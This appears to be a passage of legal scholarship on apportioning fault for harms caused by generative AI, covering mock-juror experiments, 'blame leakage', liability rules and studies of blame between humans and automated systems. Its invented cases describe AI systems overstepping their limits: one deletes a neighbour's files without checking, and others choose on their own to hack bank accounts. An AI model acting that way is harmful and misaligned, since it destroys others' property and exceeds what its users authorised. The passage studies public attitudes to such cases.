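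Each participant judged two of four invented cases, and in every case the victim had lost $100,000. In one, two neighbours kept their business data on a shared server. One of them asked an AI system to fix a slow website without mentioning the other's files, and the system deleted those files to free up space. Their owner had ignored two emails recommending backups. The other cases concerned a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript. All four involved general-purpose generative AI, and in each case one company had both developed and deployed it.

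Participants first learned that legally relevant fault requires a lack of care, a but-for cause and foreseeable harm. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.
3. They learned the rules that would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed how much the victim would receive.

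In the first phase, 69 (36%) of the 190 participants whose answers qualified for this analysis put some fault on the AI system in at least one case. One participant assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the files "without checking with anyone first". California's ban on the defence that an AI acted on its own would not stop jurors from blaming an AI, because they can come up with the idea without hearing it from a defendant. People who attributed more feelings or self-control to the AI systems they used in daily life were at most slightly more likely to blame the one in the case.

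The second phase showed where that fault went. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when fault moves from the AI system to the user or the victim instead of to the deployer. For example, three participants gave the same first answer about the leaked manuscript but different second answers. The last column shows what the victim would receive under comparative negligence if both defendants could pay.

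| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | not applicable |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | none | $90,000 |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | none | $88,000 |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | none | $75,000 |

Participant A gave all of the AI system's 15% to the deployer, so there was no leakage. Participant C gave more to the victim and the user and reduced the deployer's share. The estimate of leakage runs from 27% to 73% because of Participant B, who kept the three human parties' shares in the same proportions and scaled them up to total 100%.

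B's answer counts as leakage if the deployer ought to absorb all of the AI system's fault. By that measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had put fault on the AI system (73%). It went only to the user in 31 answers, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. If scaling up everyone's share is acceptable, B's answer does not count as leakage, and blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This second measure excludes two answers that had given the AI system 100% of the fault, because they had no other shares to scale up.

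The 73% figure therefore depends on a view about who should answer for an AI system. There are good reasons for it, since an employer answers for an employee and a manufacturer for a defective product, but a participant who had never heard of that view made no mistake by scaling up the shares. The 27% figure is better evidence that people changed their minds about the victim or the user.

However, the lower figure can miss serious leakage. Suppose a juror first gives 60% to the AI system, 20% each to the user and the victim, and nothing to the deployer, because the juror attributes the deployer's failings to the AI system. Scaling the remaining shares up to 100% gives the user and the victim 50% each. The victim's award falls from $80,000 to $50,000 and the deployer pays nothing, but the second measure shows no leakage. Neither measure accounts for the possibility that some people might have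 changed their answers anyway when asked again, because there was no comparison group that kept the AI system as an option.

Individual participants were also rather inconsistent in the percentages they assigned. They had said whether each party caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. They usually assigned at least as much fault to parties with more of these features as to parties with fewer. But when a participant gave the same three answers for two parties, the two shares of fault were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Such inconsistent percentages are a weak basis for a rule under which a defendant owes far more at 51% than at 50%.

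### Whether joint and several liability would help

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. They think it would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who has no money. But jurors who learned of such a rule might find a wealthy company slightly at fault when it wasn't, so that the victim gets paid.

The third phase tested this. A third of the participants learned only comparative negligence and several liability, which have no threshold. The rest learned one rule with a threshold. Only 10 of their 258 answers changed in a way that crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Participants whose answers crossed it seldom admitted why. One who had learned that victims get nothing at 50% or more lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, called this "a small adjustment" and gave the same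 reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming, without any basis in the case, that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe.

The result for joint and several liability is reassuring. Participants who learned that rule had put no fault on the deployer in 58 answers, and they added some in only two of those. But no real victim was waiting for the money, no lawyer was blaming the company, and participants did not have to persuade 11 other jurors. Across all four rules with a threshold, participants were 3.9 percentage points more likely to end on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim, a small difference that chance alone would not easily explain.

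In the manuscript case, suppose the AI system's 15% share moves entirely to the user, so that the victim bears 10% of the responsibility, the deployer 40% and the user 50%. If the user has no money, the victim receives $40,000 under several liability and $90,000 under joint and several liability. Joint and several liability therefore works as a remedy, and it gives the victim more than the $55,000 that the deployer would have paid under several liability if it had absorbed the AI system's share.

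If the 15% moves to the victim instead, the victim's share rises to 25% and the award cannot exceed $75,000 under either rule, so the remedy does not recover the lost $15,000. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the 23 answers in which blame shifted only to the victim, but it also applies to the 17 answers in which blame shifted to both, because the victim received some of it. The remedy also does not help if the jury finds the deployer blameless, because joint and several liability applies only to a party with some fault.

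It also does not protect a user who can pay. After paying the victim, the deployer could recover 50% of the loss from the user, including the 15% that jurors had first assigned to the AI system, so the user would still be the moral crumple zone.

A more direct remedy would be to let jurors assign the AI system a share of responsibility and have the judge add it to the deployer's, as the Pennsylvania court added an employee's share to the employer's. This would protect victims and users. It would need legislation, because vicarious liability does not extend to programs. Legislators would also have to decide whether the share should go to the developer or the deployer if they are different companies. The deployer could fairly object to paying for a share that jurors assigned to a machine without finding that anyone was careless.

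### How people divide blame between a human and a machine

*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) examined how people assign blame for crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both did, people blamed the automated system less than the human. Awad and colleagues worried that juries might therefore be too lenient about faulty automation, and suggested that national safety rules might be needed. The 67% that jurors in *Benavides* assigned to the driver fits this result, although one verdict cannot confirm it.

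Later studies do not all agree. Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found in 2021 that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in the situations they tested. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2025 study of driving with a similar result, and another from that year in which people judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare. The driving results may both be right, because people can think worse of an automated car than of a human driver in the same situation, yet still put most of the blame on a human who was supposed to supervise the car.

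Some people hold the human responsible even when the human has no driving to do. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a crash involving a self-driving ambulance whose crew would not need to touch the steering wheel or pedals. For a crash on a non-emergency journey, 21 (62%) named the onboard crew as most responsible, eight named the system or its manufacturer, and five named the fire department. Those who chose the crew for both emergency and non-emergency journeys gave it about 85% of the responsibility. The group was small and came from one station, and the answers may express professional pride as much as a view about control.

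Carro and Lagnado examined how the division of responsibility changes with the AI system's freedom to choose. They ran five online experiments with nearly 700 British and American participants, who read about a general-purpose AI system that hacked bank accounts after an exchange with a user. The participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100 for causing the loss and for blame, so raising one rating did not require lowering another. The table gives the averages from the experiment that varied the AI system's freedom.

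| What happened | User, cause | AI, cause | User, blame | AI, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack the bank | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The user mentioned needing money, and the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People shifted most of the responsibility from the user to the AI system once the system chose the means, and letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. A hiring filter resembles a system that chooses only the means in one respect, because the employer asks for good candidates and the filter may have learned its own way of finding them. If people reason similarly about filters, jurors might be too lenient with an employer that never asked what its filter was measuring. But a filter that ranks applicants badly looks much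 less like a deliberate wrongdoer than a system that decides to rob a bank does.

People also judged humans more harshly than AI systems for the same act. When the roles were reversed, with the AI asking for money and a human choosing to hack the bank, people gave the human a causal rating of over 92, compared with 80 for the AI that had made the same choice.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway. Adding this developer did not significantly change the causal rating of the user or the AI system. In the version where the AI system chose to hack the bank, the developer had not tested its security properly, and received the highest causal rating, 82. The user's rating was 38, down from 51 in the earlier experiment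 without a developer. The AI system's rating was 73, down from 80, but this difference was small enough to be chance.

This suggests that people excuse the user, but not the AI system, when they hear about a careless developer. The evidence for this difference is weak, though. The user's rating fell by 13 points and the AI system's by 6, but a direct test did not show that the user's rating fell reliably more. The two experiments also used different participants and slightly different stories. The later story added that the user had left the AI unsupervised while shopping, and omitted that he wanted the money for a political campaign.

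Describing the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although he had typed the same request. The planning model scored 69 and the tool 78. A defence lawyer could use this effect by describing the client's AI system to a jury as a chain of separate components.

Such results are evidence of how juries may behave, which helps lawyers negotiate settlements and judges write instructions, but they are poor evidence of who ought to be responsible. The number of parts an engineer counts in a machine does not affect what its user could control or should have known, so a rating that halves when the count changes cannot reliably measure what the user deserves.

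Carro and Lagnado think their findings run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible when the AI system had acted on its own. But Matthias's argument was about whether blaming a human would be fair, and people can blame someone unfairly. In the case where the AI system chose to hack the bank, the developer had also carelessly skipped tests that experts thought could have revealed the danger, so even someone who believes in responsibility gaps would not expect one there.
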